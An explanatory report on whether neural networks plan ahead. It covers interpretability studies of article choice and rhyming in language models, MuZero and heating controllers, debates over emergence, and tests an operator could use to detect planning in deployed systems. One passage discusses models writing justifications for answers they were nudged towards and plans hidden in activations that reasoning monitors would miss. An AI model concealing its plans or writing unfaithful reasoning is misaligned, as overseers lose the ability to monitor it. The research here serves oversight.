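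The other explanation is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that their models also chose between "is" and "are" according to the number that followed, and a phrase like "is 1" is unlikely to be stored as a single word. That seems right, although these are still choices made one word ahead. The evidence also varies by language. In Spanish, the models were much less reliable at choosing "la", and the interventions had almost no effect because few noun features were active. In Chinese, changing the features for an upcoming noun changed the measure word before it (like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread") in 52% of cases for the largest model, but this test had only ten sentences.

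Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found the effect far more widely. They tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion weights on questions whose answers need different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart". For each pair of nouns, they averaged the activations over the questions that suggest each noun and took the difference between the two averages. In all 23 models, adding this difference at the end of a question changed the answer and, before the answer appeared, shifted the choice of article toward the one that fits the new answer. The two results are compatible, because it is easier to shift how often a model writes "an" than to get reliably correct articles. Small models seem to have a weak connection from noun to article, which becomes strong enough to determine the output only in larger models.

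None of this requires pre-caching, because representing "accountant" helps the model predict the next token, "an". Even training each position only to predict its next token would reinforce that representation. The small myopia gap that Wu and colleagues found in GPT-2 is therefore not evidence against this kind of planning, and the experiments with "a" and "an" don't show that a model makes its current prediction worse in order to prepare for later words.

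### Choosing a rhyme early

Looking further ahead helps in writing a rhyming couplet. The second line has to end in a certain sound, and a writer who thinks of the last word early can build the line around it. A 2025 Anthropic study found signs of this in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a first line about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", the model wrote that his hunger was like a starving rabbit. Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

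When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The comparison with an animal disappeared along with the word "rabbit", so the middle of the line depended on the planned ending. In another test, they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into the model across 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases, often after words that led up to it naturally.

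Anthropic's evidence of backward planning is the most vivid for any language model, but it comes from a few examples. Maar and colleagues point out that outsiders can't reproduce it, because the model is closed and the method needs costly auxiliary networks. Anthropic says the method reveals only part of what happens inside the model.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same thing in Qwen-3 models and found a different process. The models showed little sign of a planned ending when they began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line end became active and directed the model's attention back to the end of the first line, from which it copied the required sound. To test this account, the researchers boosted these features early in the second line, and most of the models rhymed more than two tokens too soon. Suppressing the features cut the rhyming rate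 below 20% in all but the smallest model, on couplets that the models had originally rhymed every time.

The first line's rhyme features controlled the ending of the second line. When the researchers suppressed them and boosted the features of a different rhyme, the largest models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a fair result given that they rhyme correctly only about 60% of the time without intervention. The words in the middle of the second line also changed.

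The changed words in the middle of the line may not help the model reach the new rhyme, however. To check, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original second line and from the altered one, and had the model complete both while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the altered words had prepared for that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often when completing the altered line. It produced the rhyme about equally often with either line, so there was little backward planning in these couplets.

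The researchers did find short-range preparation. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the phrase "in the night". When they boosted such features while a model continued a children's story, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase that suited the feature's word, such as "a recurring dream". But the 14-billion-parameter model produced the word in a coherent sentence adapted to it in only about 10% of cases.

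### Does the rhyme shape the line?

Maar and colleagues reach a more positive conclusion about couplets. They deleted the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the models to fill in the missing word. Only the remaining words of the second line could suggest the rhyme, or that one was needed at all. In every case, the models chose words from the original rhyme family more often than chance. When the researchers had steered the couplet towards a different rhyme, the rest of the line tended to suggest that rhyme instead. In one example, a line that had ended "where true joy will sing" became "bathed in a golden light".

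The two tests measure different things. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it filled in the last word, which gave it a strong hint and left little for the words of the line to add. Maar and colleagues removed all other hints, so their test can detect quite weak effects, and even a weak effect can produce a better-than-chance result. A reasonable reading of both is that the coming rhyme slightly influences the line in many models and strongly shapes it in few.

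Some of that influence may also come from association. Steering at the last word of the first line changes more than its sound. If the model's representation of that word becomes more like "rain" and "pain", the next line may drift towards weather or suffering, making "rain" a likely ending even if the model never worked backwards from it. Maar and colleagues averaged over 85 first lines for each rhyme, which should remove most of the particular meanings, but perhaps not all. The article test is less open to this objection because "an" has no meaning that could suggest an eye.

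Maar and colleagues' findings inside one model, Gemma-2 9B, also look a lot like late retrieval. Two attention heads read from the end of the first line throughout the second, but they affected the next word mainly towards the end of the second line. In four couplets, copying just these two heads' outputs from a steered run reproduced 59 to 93% of the steering's effect on word choice.

### Information at the line break

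A model could store the rhyme in two places, and the location affects whether this counts as preparation. At the last word of the first line, say "fright", the activations encode how that word sounds. This information is at most a breadcrumb, because it describes a word already in the text and a later position can read it from there. A representation of the coming rhyme at the line break that follows is closer to a plan, because the network has moved the information forward before it needs it.

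Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested both places in 14 models from three families, with up to 70 billion weights. Linear probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme, and in all three families the signal there grew stronger with size. The researchers then used activation patching. They ran the model on a line ending in "fright" and replaced its activations at one position with those from the same line ending in "fear". If the model relies on that position, its second line should now rhyme with "fear". These are the percentages of second lines that did switch to the other rhyme, when the researchers replaced the activations of every layer:

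| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3 27B relied on the line break. Patching one layer at a time showed that only the last word mattered in early layers. Around layer 30, its influence fell and the line break's rose, peaking at 63% at layer 33. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads that move information from the last word to the line break. Passing the other rhyme through these heads alone changed the ending in 57% of cases.

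In the other models, a probe could detect the coming rhyme in activations that seemed to have no effect on the ending. This is a clear example of the gap between what a network encodes and what it uses, though it doesn't quite prove that those activations are unused. A model might get the rhyme from both the line break and the word before it, and rely on the word when the two disagree. Patching the line break alone would then change nothing. Maar and colleagues suspect something similar, since information can flow directly from that word to later positions, bypassing the line break. A stricter test would block this direct route and then patch the line break.

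Each percentage in the table also comes from only five pairs of words, with 20 samples for each pair. Ma and Rui did not measure whether the words before the rhyme prepared for it, so their result concerns only forward planning. Still, size evidently isn't sufficient for this handoff, since a model with 70 billion weights lacks it and Gemma-3 27B, with 27 billion, has it. Nobody has yet explained why Gemma-3 27B has it.

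### Probes that read a future answer

The rhyme results are relevant to a broader claim that models plan their responses. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025), Dong and colleagues reported that probes applied to a model's activations at the end of a prompt could predict features of the answer before the model began to write it. They took this as evidence of planning.

Hanna and Ameisen repeated one of these experiments with an intervention added. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence that introduces an animal. On Llama-3 8B, one of the models that Dong and colleagues had used, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted the animal well, with a score of 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 in nearly every layer. (There were four possible animals.)

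The researchers then replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the model had stored its choice there, the new animal should have appeared. In every model they tested, it appeared less than 10% of the time, and in most cases the original animal didn't change.

The patch covered only the last position, so a model might also have kept information about its choice at earlier positions. But the sentences showed no sign of backward planning. A typical one introduced "a small, curious fox", a description that would fit many other animals. A simpler explanation is that the story makes some animals more likely than others, the probe detects this, and the model chooses an animal when it reaches that word.

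Language models seem to carry information about distant words mainly where the text constrains what those words can be. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict a model's own output eight tokens ahead in a general collection of text. In models of up to 70 billion weights, the probes did no better than guessing from how common each word is. The probes did far better in the couplets, where the rhyming word came an average of eight tokens after the line break.

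### Does reinforcement learning add pressure to plan?

All the training described so far in this section used teacher forcing, which weakens the incentive to prepare. If a model predicts "a" where the text has "an", its loss on that token rises slightly, but training then supplies "an", so "accountant" is no harder to predict. The star-graph transformers failed in a similar situation because they always saw the correct path up to that point.

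After this basic training, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a whole answer and receives a reward for it. The model now has to continue from words it wrote itself. If it has written "a" and the noun that fits best needs "an", it must either produce an ungrammatical phrase or find another noun, and either could reduce the reward. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that such training may put more pressure on a model to plan, but they don't test this.

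The nearest evidence compares *base* models, which have had only the basic training, with *instruction-tuned* versions, which have had further training to follow requests. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally scored higher on their measures of planning, and they suggest that further training may strengthen planning. Hanna and Ameisen found that base models were slightly better at choosing "an", while tuned models were much better at choosing "is" when one animal remained. They attribute the difference to the training data, since tuning includes a lot of mathematics, while the task of choosing "an" is more like ordinary text.

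Neither comparison isolates reinforcement learning, because instruction tuning usually also includes training on example answers. Tuned models also rhyme better, and in Maar and colleagues' results all the rhyme measures rise together. A tuned model could therefore score higher on planning just because it is better at rhyming. A proper test would train two copies of the same model, one with reinforcement learning and the other by teacher forcing on the same number of similar answers, and run the same interventions on both. If the two copies were equally skilled overall but the reinforcement-learning copy more often chose earlier words to suit later ones, that would be good evidence that reinforcement learning increases planning.

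Developers can also train look-ahead directly. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) trains a model to run several steps of hidden computation before it commits to a token, which improved its results on puzzles such as Sudoku. Because this planning was explicitly trained, it is weak evidence of what reward alone would produce.

The question remains open for the most capable models. The causal tests on couplets and articles cover open models of up to 70 billion weights and one closed model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The more detailed work on features covers only much smaller models. Hanna and Ameisen mention that suitable transcoders for large open models are still scarce.

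### Written plans and hidden ones

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can contain a plan. Maar and colleagues call planning *explicit* when the plan is part of the model's output and *implicit* when it exists only in the activations. Explicit planning requires much less of the network at any one step, because once the model has written "end the line with 'rabbit'", that instruction is part of the input for every later word. A model could therefore write good plans while its activations prepare for hardly anything beyond the next word. For this reason, Hanna and Ameisen switched off Qwen-3's written reasoning in their couplet experiments.

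A model's written reasoning can also depend on something it leaves out. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model nudged towards a wrong answer often writes a justification for it. Maar and colleagues count this as implicit planning, since the answer seems to be settled before the reasoning is written. The case for backward planning is good here, because the answer shapes a long stretch of text. But the nudge is already in the prompt, so the model may not have had to work out the answer in advance. It could have referred back to the nudge at each step.

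People who monitor models by reading their reasoning would miss any plan that exists only in the activations. Hanna and Ameisen give this risk as a reason for their study, which found little complex hidden planning in Qwen-3. Reinforcement learning could increase hidden planning by rewarding a model for preparing answers internally, or reduce it by teaching the model to write its plans down.

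## Designed and emergent planning compared

Engineers write the planning procedure in a designed planner, so they know where its predictions are and can turn the procedure off. Model predictive control and the game-playing program MuZero are both designed planners, but engineers have less control over MuZero because it learns its own model of the world. Engineers don't build a plan into a known part of a language model, so researchers have to search its activations for one.

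### Model predictive control

Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, used model predictive control to heat an occupied house in Switzerland. Their controller looked eight hours ahead in steps of 15 minutes, so each plan contained 32 heating decisions. In its basic form, a controller of this kind chooses the decisions $u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}$ that minimise

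$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \text{energy}(u_i) + \rho \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i^2.$$

Here $s_i$ is how many degrees the predicted temperature at step $i$ lies outside the comfort limits, and $\rho$ is a weight the engineer picks. The predictions come from a model, $x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i, w_i)$, which estimates the next state of the house from its present state $x_i$, the heating $u_i$ and the weather forecast $w_i$.

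In a made-up case, the window is two hours and the room is at 20 degrees, the lower limit. A frost in the second hour will cool the room by two degrees. An hour of heating adds one degree and costs 1, and $\rho$ is 5.

| Plan | Predicted temperatures | Energy | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off, off | 20, 18 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Off, on | 20, 19 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| On, off | 21, 19 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
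| On, on | 21, 20 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The controller picks the last plan, turns the heating on and discards the rest. An hour later, it measures the room again and solves the problem for the next two hours, so it can still correct for a frost that comes late. With a one-hour window, the frost would be outside the window, so the controller would leave the heating off and the room would end up at 19 degrees at best. It would also let the room fall to 19 if the engineer lowered $\rho$ to 0.5, since heating for both hours would then count for more than the discomfort.

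Engineers use penalty weights to control how a planner prepares. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, ran a controller that planned 24 hours ahead for a month in an occupied house in Indiana. The target was 18 degrees until six in the morning and 20 degrees after that. A heavy penalty for deviating from the target at night would have stopped the controller from preheating the house for the morning, so the researchers multiplied the penalty by 0.2 at night and by 1.1 during the day. If this controller heats before dawn, an engineer can trace that behaviour to these weights.

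The model is also a separate part that engineers can replace. Shi and Jones tried four kinds of model in a simulated house, including a neural network, and left the rest of the controller unchanged. They allowed an average comfort violation of 0.02 kelvin-hours per step (one kelvin-hour is one degree outside the limits for one hour). All four versions ended up between 0.0197 and 0.0198. The controller compared the actual violations with the allowance after each step and adjusted its temperature limits to compensate, so the similar results don't show that the models were equally accurate.

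A designed planner can fail when its model or its forecast is wrong, but engineers can often work out which. Suppose the log shows that the controller predicted a room temperature of 20.5 degrees at five o'clock, with −2 degrees outside, but the room only reached 19.5. If it was −2 outside and the heat pump delivered the planned heat, the model of the house is probably wrong. If it was −8 outside, the forecast was wrong.

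### MuZero

No engineer could write down a short set of equations for an Atari video game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero, which learns a model and then searches it. It has three learned functions:

1. The *representation function* turns recent observations into a list of numbers, the hidden state.
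2. The *dynamics function* takes a hidden state and a possible action, and estimates the next hidden state and the reward.
3. The *prediction function* takes a hidden state, and outputs a probability for each next action and a value, which is the estimated return from there.

Before each move, Monte Carlo tree search uses these functions to build a tree of possible futures. One round of the search, called a simulation, starts from the current position and follows the tree, at each point choosing the action $a$ with the highest score

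$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}.$$

$Q(a)$ is the average value found so far after action $a$, and $P(a)$ is the action's probability according to the prediction function. The search has tried the action $n(a)$ times and all actions at this point $N$ times in total. The constant $c$ is about 1.25 unless the search is very large. Suppose move A has a probability of 0.75 and an average value of 0.50 after 30 tries, while move B has a probability of 0.25 and an average value of 0.55 after 4 tries. Their scores are about 0.68 and 0.91, so the search tries B next.

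When a simulation reaches a future state that isn't in the tree yet, it adds that state using one call to the dynamics function and one to the prediction function. It then updates the averages for every action on the path. MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games, then chose an action based on how often the search had tried each one.

Training follows real games for five steps at a time and adjusts all three functions together, so that the predicted rewards match the real ones, the probabilities match the results of the search, and the values match what happened later in the game. Hidden states don't have to resemble the game, so the model can leave out anything that doesn't affect these quantities. The system still matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that searches with the real rules, in chess, shogi and Go. In Go, the learned model remained useful even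 in searches 100 times longer than those it was trained with.

MuZero's predictions are harder to read than those of a heating planner. An engineer can log every reward, value and probability in the search tree, but the hidden states are just numbers. For *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained versions of MuZero together with a *decoder*, a network that turns hidden states back into pictures of the game. In Go and Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, the pictures were accurate for a few imagined moves but blurred after 20. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as balls and ghosts blurred sooner. Some branches of the Gomoku tree contained a stone on an occupied point, or moves played after the game was over.

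MuZero can play well despite such errors because the search averages many values. If the true value of a move is 0.5 and the search finds 0.7, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4, each estimate is wrong but the average is right. In Go, averaged values were much more accurate than single ones. This works only if the errors go in both directions, which may be why more search didn't always help. In two Atari games, Breakout and Ms. Pacman, Guei and colleagues' versions scored lower once the number of simulations reached the thousands. (Their networks were much smaller than the original, so the full-size program may cope better.)

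### Side by side

The table compares both planners with the Sokoban network, which is the best-understood emergent planner.

| | Model predictive control | MuZero | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the model? | In separate equations or a separate fitted model | In a separate network, the dynamics function | Spread through the weights, where researchers had to find it |
| Who sets the horizon? | The engineer | Engineers set the number of simulations, and the search determines how deep it goes | Nobody directly; it depends on the training and the task |
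| Can an operator log its predictions? | Yes, in ordinary units such as degrees | Rewards, values and probabilities, yes; imagined positions only with a decoder | Only with probes or channels that researchers have identified, and with some errors |
| Can an operator switch planning off? | Yes, if there is another controller to take over | The search, yes, but the policy keeps some of its benefits | Not cleanly; erasing the stored paths also disrupts play |
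| What can tests cover? | The model, the forecast and the optimiser, each on its own | The learned functions and the search, each on its own | The network's behaviour, and whichever internal facts researchers think to test |
| How does it fail? | Through a wrong model, a bad forecast or badly chosen weights | Through errors that build up in long imagined futures | Through incomplete paths, or a longer path that wins because it formed first |

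A designed planner can also output its plan before acting on it. *Scalable Supervisory HVAC Control for Linear Objectives* (2026) suggests solving the heating problem once a day, so that a human operator could check the temperature schedule before the building follows it. This should work well when forecasts rarely change and the heating follows the schedule closely. Otherwise, the planner has to keep replanning, and nobody could approve every new plan by hand. The Sokoban network, by contrast, outputs only its next move.

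Planning is easiest to switch off in the Swiss house, where Shi and Jones's planner only sent target water temperatures to the heat pump. Without the planner, the heat pump could go back to its usual heating curve. By contrast, Taufeeque and colleagues could erase the Sokoban network's paths only because they had first worked out which channels held them. In a network that nobody has studied so closely, researchers would not know what to erase.

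The horizon is also less certain in an emergent planner. The discount factor an engineer picks influences how far ahead a trained network looks, but doesn't fix the distance. The paths in Sokoban, for instance, can extend beyond the effective horizon. A designed planner with an eight-hour horizon cannot take account of a frost nine hours away, and anyone can read that limit from its settings.

Designed planners do not always perform better. Bush and colleagues note that networks of the Sokoban type have outperformed MuZero at Sokoban. But when Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero's network on Ms. Pacman with a model-free method and no search, it learned more slowly and reached a much lower score. The better choice for a developer may depend on the task.

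### Between designed and emergent

Many systems fall somewhere between the columns of the table. The following examples run roughly from the most to the least designed:

1. In Mulayim and colleagues' model predictive controller, engineers chose the form of the house model, fitted it in advance and wrote the objective.
2. The same researchers tested a second controller that planned with the same form of model but learned the numbers in both the model and its internal objective, and kept updating them while in use.
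3. MuZero has a designed search, but its model learns its own hidden states.
4. Leela's network learned from the results of a search and can choose moves without one.
5. Freeman and colleagues' pole-balancing agent had a built-in place for a model but no search.
6. The Sokoban network had only a memory shaped like the board, and language models have even less structure that suits planning.

The second controller saved 20.9% of the heating energy, compared with 18.1% for the first, but the uncertainty was large enough that either could be better. The second controller still plans explicitly, but its forecasts are less reliable. In earlier work on controllers of this type, training only for accurate predictions gave better forecasts but worse control than training for prediction and action together. A model that has learned to produce good actions can therefore be useful even if its forecasts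 are somewhat wrong.

MuZero can move from the third place to the fourth. It played Atari games well with a single simulation per move, which means it just followed the prediction function's probabilities. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of the search during training. Zhu writes that in a related method, where a policy practises inside a learned world model, optimisation is "amortized into the policy parameters". The developer does the planning computation once, during training, and the finished policy can then act without solving a planning problem at every step.

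To save computing time, a company might train a small network to copy the decisions of its heating planner, then install the network in every house. The heating records might barely change, but the company would lose the forecasts it used to log, and it would not know whether the network looks ahead or has memorised what the planner usually does.

### What "emergent" means

Researchers often call the systems at the end of the list emergent, but the best-known definition of the word is about scale. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. *Emergence* (2025) quotes their test for tasks that a model does from a few examples in its prompt. Performance must stay random up to a certain scale, then rise well above random. Wei and colleagues' examples include multi-digit arithmetic and unscrambling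 words, according to *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026).

Schaeffer and colleagues objected in 2023 that such a jump can come from how researchers score the task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument that all-or-nothing scores, such as whether the whole answer is exactly right, rise sharply with scale, while the probability the model gives each correct token increases smoothly.

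If a plan has ten steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability $p$, the whole plan succeeds with probability $p^{10}$.

| Success rate of each step | Average number of correct steps | Success rate of the whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 7 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

When the accuracy of each step rises from 0.50 to 0.80, the plan still nearly always fails. A smaller rise, from 0.80 to 0.95, increases the plan's success rate by 49 percentage points. A small test can make this jump look even sharper, because even when the system gets 70% of steps right, a test of 20 plans has a 56% chance of finding no successes.

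Reporting only whether a system can or can't plan adds another jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a pass mark can turn a smooth score into a sudden change from 0 to 1. If a system passes when at least half its plans succeed, it fails with a single-step success rate of 0.93 and passes with 0.94. Anyone who had measured single steps could have predicted this, if the steps are independent. A planner that notices and repairs its own mistakes would do better than the table's figures, and one whose early mistakes make later steps harder could do worse.

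### Replies and newer evidence

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) collects several replies to Schaeffer and colleagues. Du and colleagues compared models by *pre-training loss*, which measures how badly they predict text, instead of by size. They found that certain abilities appear only once the loss falls below a tipping point, and that the tipping point remains even with continuous scores. If that is right, the ten-step effect can't explain every jump. But researchers have to train models on both sides of a tipping point to locate it, so the result helps more with later models than with the first to cross it.

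Another reply is that a smooth improvement can still cross a practical threshold. Suppose an older method gets a ten-step job right half the time. A new planner does worse than the older method if each step succeeds 93% of the time but better at 94%, so a one-point improvement is enough for it to make sense for a company to switch. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is compatible with this, because it concerns how abilities grow rather than when they become useful.

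Lu and colleagues are sceptical for a different reason. They argue that supposedly emergent abilities come from a combination of learning from examples in the prompt, memory and knowledge of language. This may well explain many benchmark results and make them less mysterious, but an ability with an ordinary explanation can still have arisen without anyone designing it.

The newest evidence doesn't settle whether abrupt changes in models are real. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports them in very small models, which suggests they don't require large scale. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* reports results consistent with abrupt changes, but from too narrow a range of models to be sure. Some abrupt changes are probably real, but a jump in a pass/fail score is weak evidence of one.

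*From Approximation to Emergence* lists checks that would strengthen a claim of emergence. Researchers should use a continuous score where they can, separate easy tasks from hard ones, vary the prompts and remove the examples from them. They should also look for an internal change that precedes the visible jump, and use interventions to test whether it causes the new behaviour. The planning research does fairly well on intervention tests, but it provides little evidence of a sudden jump, either during the Sokoban network's training or across the sizes of Qwen-3.

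### Unspecified, unpredicted and sudden

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that researchers use "emergent" both for sudden or surprising jumps and for abilities that a model was not explicitly trained to have. Since a surprise need not be sudden, there are really three separate claims:

- An ability is *unspecified* if no explicit directive asked for it.
- It is *unpredicted* if nobody responsible for the system expected it.
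- It is *sudden* if it goes from negligible to useful over a small increase in training or scale.

An ability can meet any one of these conditions without the others. Researchers did not specify planning in Sokoban, but they chose the game because it requires planning, so they can't have been very surprised to find it. A system explicitly trained to carry out ten-step plans could suddenly start passing its test, even though its developers could have predicted when this would happen from its score on single steps. A news recommender that gradually learned to make its readers more predictable would be an unpleasant surprise to its owner.

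Schaeffer and colleagues' objection applies to claims about suddenness and, to some extent, predictability, but not to the claim that nobody specified the ability. Someone could accept the whole objection and still think that a network trained only on reward had learned to plan.

How suddenly an ability appears mainly affects how often the person responsible for a system should test it. If the success rate per step rises from 0.80 to 0.95 between two yearly tests, the planner will almost always fail in the first test and usually work in the second. Whether anyone has prepared for the change depends on how predictable it was. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* cites a 2022 argument by Ganguli and colleagues that dangerous abilities might appear without warning as models grow. That possibility is a good reason to measure the smaller skills that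 such abilities depend on.

Whether designers specified the ability probably matters most, because people create tests, logs and off switches for abilities they intended to build. If a heating controller learns to plan without being designed to, its operator has no record of its forecasts and no separate planner to turn off. That would be true even if the ability had developed slowly over several years and a researcher had predicted it at the start.

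## How an operator could detect the change in a deployed system

If a heating controller keeps no log of forecasts, its operator (the organisation that runs it) has to use the controller's behaviour, or its activations if the operator can access them, to infer whether it has begun to plan. Operators can adapt several laboratory tests for this purpose, but each can raise a false alarm.

### What can change in service

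A network whose weights stay fixed gains no new skills, however long it runs. Wang and colleagues' network adapted to each new episode of the two-step task with its weights fixed, but it had learned how to adapt during training. So if a network with fixed weights starts behaving differently, either it is using an existing ability in new circumstances or something else in the system has changed.

| What changes | Example | Can it create a new ability? |
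|---|---|---|
| Weights, through an update | The supplier retrains a heating controller on last winter's records | Yes |
| Weights, through continued learning | The controller adjusts itself a little every night | Yes, and on no particular date |
| Memory | A language model that manages a building can now keep notes from one day to the next | In the whole system, though not in the network |
| Tools | The same model can now send problems to a scheduling program | In the whole system, though not in the network |
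| Computation | A network makes six passes before each action instead of three | Rarely; it mostly reveals one |
| Conditions | Electricity prices start to vary by the hour | Not by themselves, but they can reveal one |

Memory and tools matter most for language models, which can read new information as text. A small neural network that controls heating has a fixed set of inputs and can't use a new one until someone retrains it. If a language model passes a scheduling problem to a planning program and follows the schedule it returns, the whole system plans even if the model itself doesn't. The operator can detect this fairly easily, because they know where the planning happens.

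The change is hardest to detect in a system that keeps learning after deployment, because there is no release date to test around. For example, the second controller that Mulayim and colleagues tried kept adjusting its model of the house while people lived there. An operator of such a system should save a copy of the weights about once a week and keep a dated list of every change to the sensors, tools, memory and computing budget. Without that list, the operator will struggle to explain an alarm.

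### Do actions come before disturbances?

The cheapest check needs only ordinary logs. Suppose a heating controller that can act every minute runs in a warehouse. Cold air comes in whenever the loading door opens, and a contact on the door records the time. The operator can measure the controller's *lead time* as follows:

1. Log the start of each disturbance with a sensor that the controller can't influence.
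2. Find the minute in which the heating rose clearly above its recent level.
3. Subtract the time of the heating rise from the time of the door opening. A positive number means that the heating rose before the door opened.
4. Repeat the calculation for random moments when the door stayed shut. Heating that often goes up and down will precede some door openings by chance.

One early start means little, so the operator needs a way to accumulate weak evidence. Factories use a *cumulative-sum test* for this kind of problem. It keeps a running total,

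$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu_0 - k),$$

where $x_t$ is the lead time at the latest door opening, $\mu_0$ is the usual lead time and $k$ is an allowance for harmless variation. The total starts at zero, and the test raises an alarm when it passes a threshold $h$.

Take a usual lead time of 0 minutes, an allowance of 1.5 and a threshold of 8. While nothing has changed, each observation pulls the total down by 1.5 on average, and the total stays near zero. If the average lead time rises to 3 minutes, each observation adds 1.5 instead. The total then passes 8 after about six door openings, since 8 divided by 1.5 is 5.3. With some invented scatter around the new average, the record might look like this:

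| Door opening | Lead time (minutes) | Change in total | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 5 | +3.5 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3 | +1.5 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 4 | +2.5 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 3 | +1.5 | 9.0 (alarm) |

How often the test raises a false alarm depends on how much lead times normally vary. If they are independent and have a standard deviation of 2 minutes, a standard approximation gives one false alarm in about 2,000 door openings. At 3 minutes, it gives one in about 80. For a door that opens 20 times a day, that means a false alarm about every three months in the first case and every four days in the second. Real lead times are probably not independent, because a cold or busy day affects many of them at once, so the true rate would be higher.

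These settings also miss small changes. If the average lead rises to only 1 minute, the total still tends to fall by 0.5 at each opening. An allowance of 0.5 would catch that change, but with 2 minutes of scatter it would also raise a false alarm about once every 80 openings.

An alarm shows only that the heating now starts earlier, and there are several dull ways for that to happen:

- A new motion sensor in the yard picks up the lorry before the door opens.
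- Deliveries have started to follow a regular timetable, and the controller has a clock among its inputs.
- The clock in the door contact has drifted by three minutes.
- Someone has moved the contact, which now triggers only when the door is fully open, after cold air has reached the thermometer.

The operator can test these one at a time by checking the clocks, replaying old recordings without the new sensor's data, and asking the drivers to come at irregular hours for a week. If the lead remains after all these tests, some other cue is probably responsible, and the operator can reasonably suspect anticipation. But lead times can't show consequence modelling here, because the door doesn't depend on the heating. They also don't reveal look-ahead that doesn't produce an early start, such as leaving the heating off because the sun will soon warm the hall.

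### Does the system accept a loss now for a gain later?

This check needs a simulator, partly because a failed test in a real building leaves the occupants without enough heat. The operator builds pairs of situations in which the same action gives the best immediate score. In only one situation of each pair, a different action leads to a larger gain later. A system that accepts a lower immediate score only when that later gain exists is responding to something connected with the future.

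Varying the delay gives a rough measure of how far ahead the system in effect looks. Suppose it can give up 1 unit of reward now to receive 2 units after $d$ steps. An agent that follows the discounted return should accept if

$$2\gamma^d > 1.$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.97$, the system should accept delays of up to 22 steps and refuse 23. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is 68 steps. If the limit moves from 22 to 68 after an update and the supplier says it didn't change the discount factor, the operator has reason to ask what caused the shift.

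The result depends on measuring the immediate score correctly. A controller that heats early may seem to waste electricity but actually sacrifice nothing, because it avoids a costly restart of the heat pump. Selection can also produce sacrifices of immediate score without any forecast, as the short-sightedness unit test showed with cooperating agents. In a system with a long horizon, the behaviour may be a habit that training reinforced, like the entries in a Q-table.

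The operator can test for a habit with a version of outcome devaluation. For example, if the controller already receives tomorrow's target temperature as an input, the operator could set that target to 12 degrees for the first time, on the grounds that the building will be empty. A controller that still heats in advance is probably following a habit. One that stops at once may be estimating whether the heat will be needed, although it could also have learned a general rule about low targets.

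### Does extra computation help?

The operator can give the system the same tasks with and without extra time before it acts, and compare the results. Some networks can use that time to run for longer, as the Sokoban network does when it gets thinking steps, and language models can use it to write more reasoning.

The operator should test the system on two groups of tasks that are about equally hard to read, where an early mistake can spoil a later step only in the first group. If extra time raised success from 60% to 75% in the first group and from 80% to 81% in the second, the system would seem to use the time for something connected with later steps. If both groups improved by 10 points, better reading of the input would explain the gain just as well, so an overall improvement wouldn't be enough to show planning.

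Extra time can also disrupt a network that wasn't trained to see the same input repeatedly, so a failure to improve is only weak evidence against planning. The check doesn't apply to a network that always makes a single fixed pass, such as the one in Leela.

### Probes on a system in use

A company that rents a closed model can't read its activations. Where the operator or supplier has access to them, a probe for future states should outperform a baseline that uses only the input, and its findings should hold up when tested by intervening on the activations.

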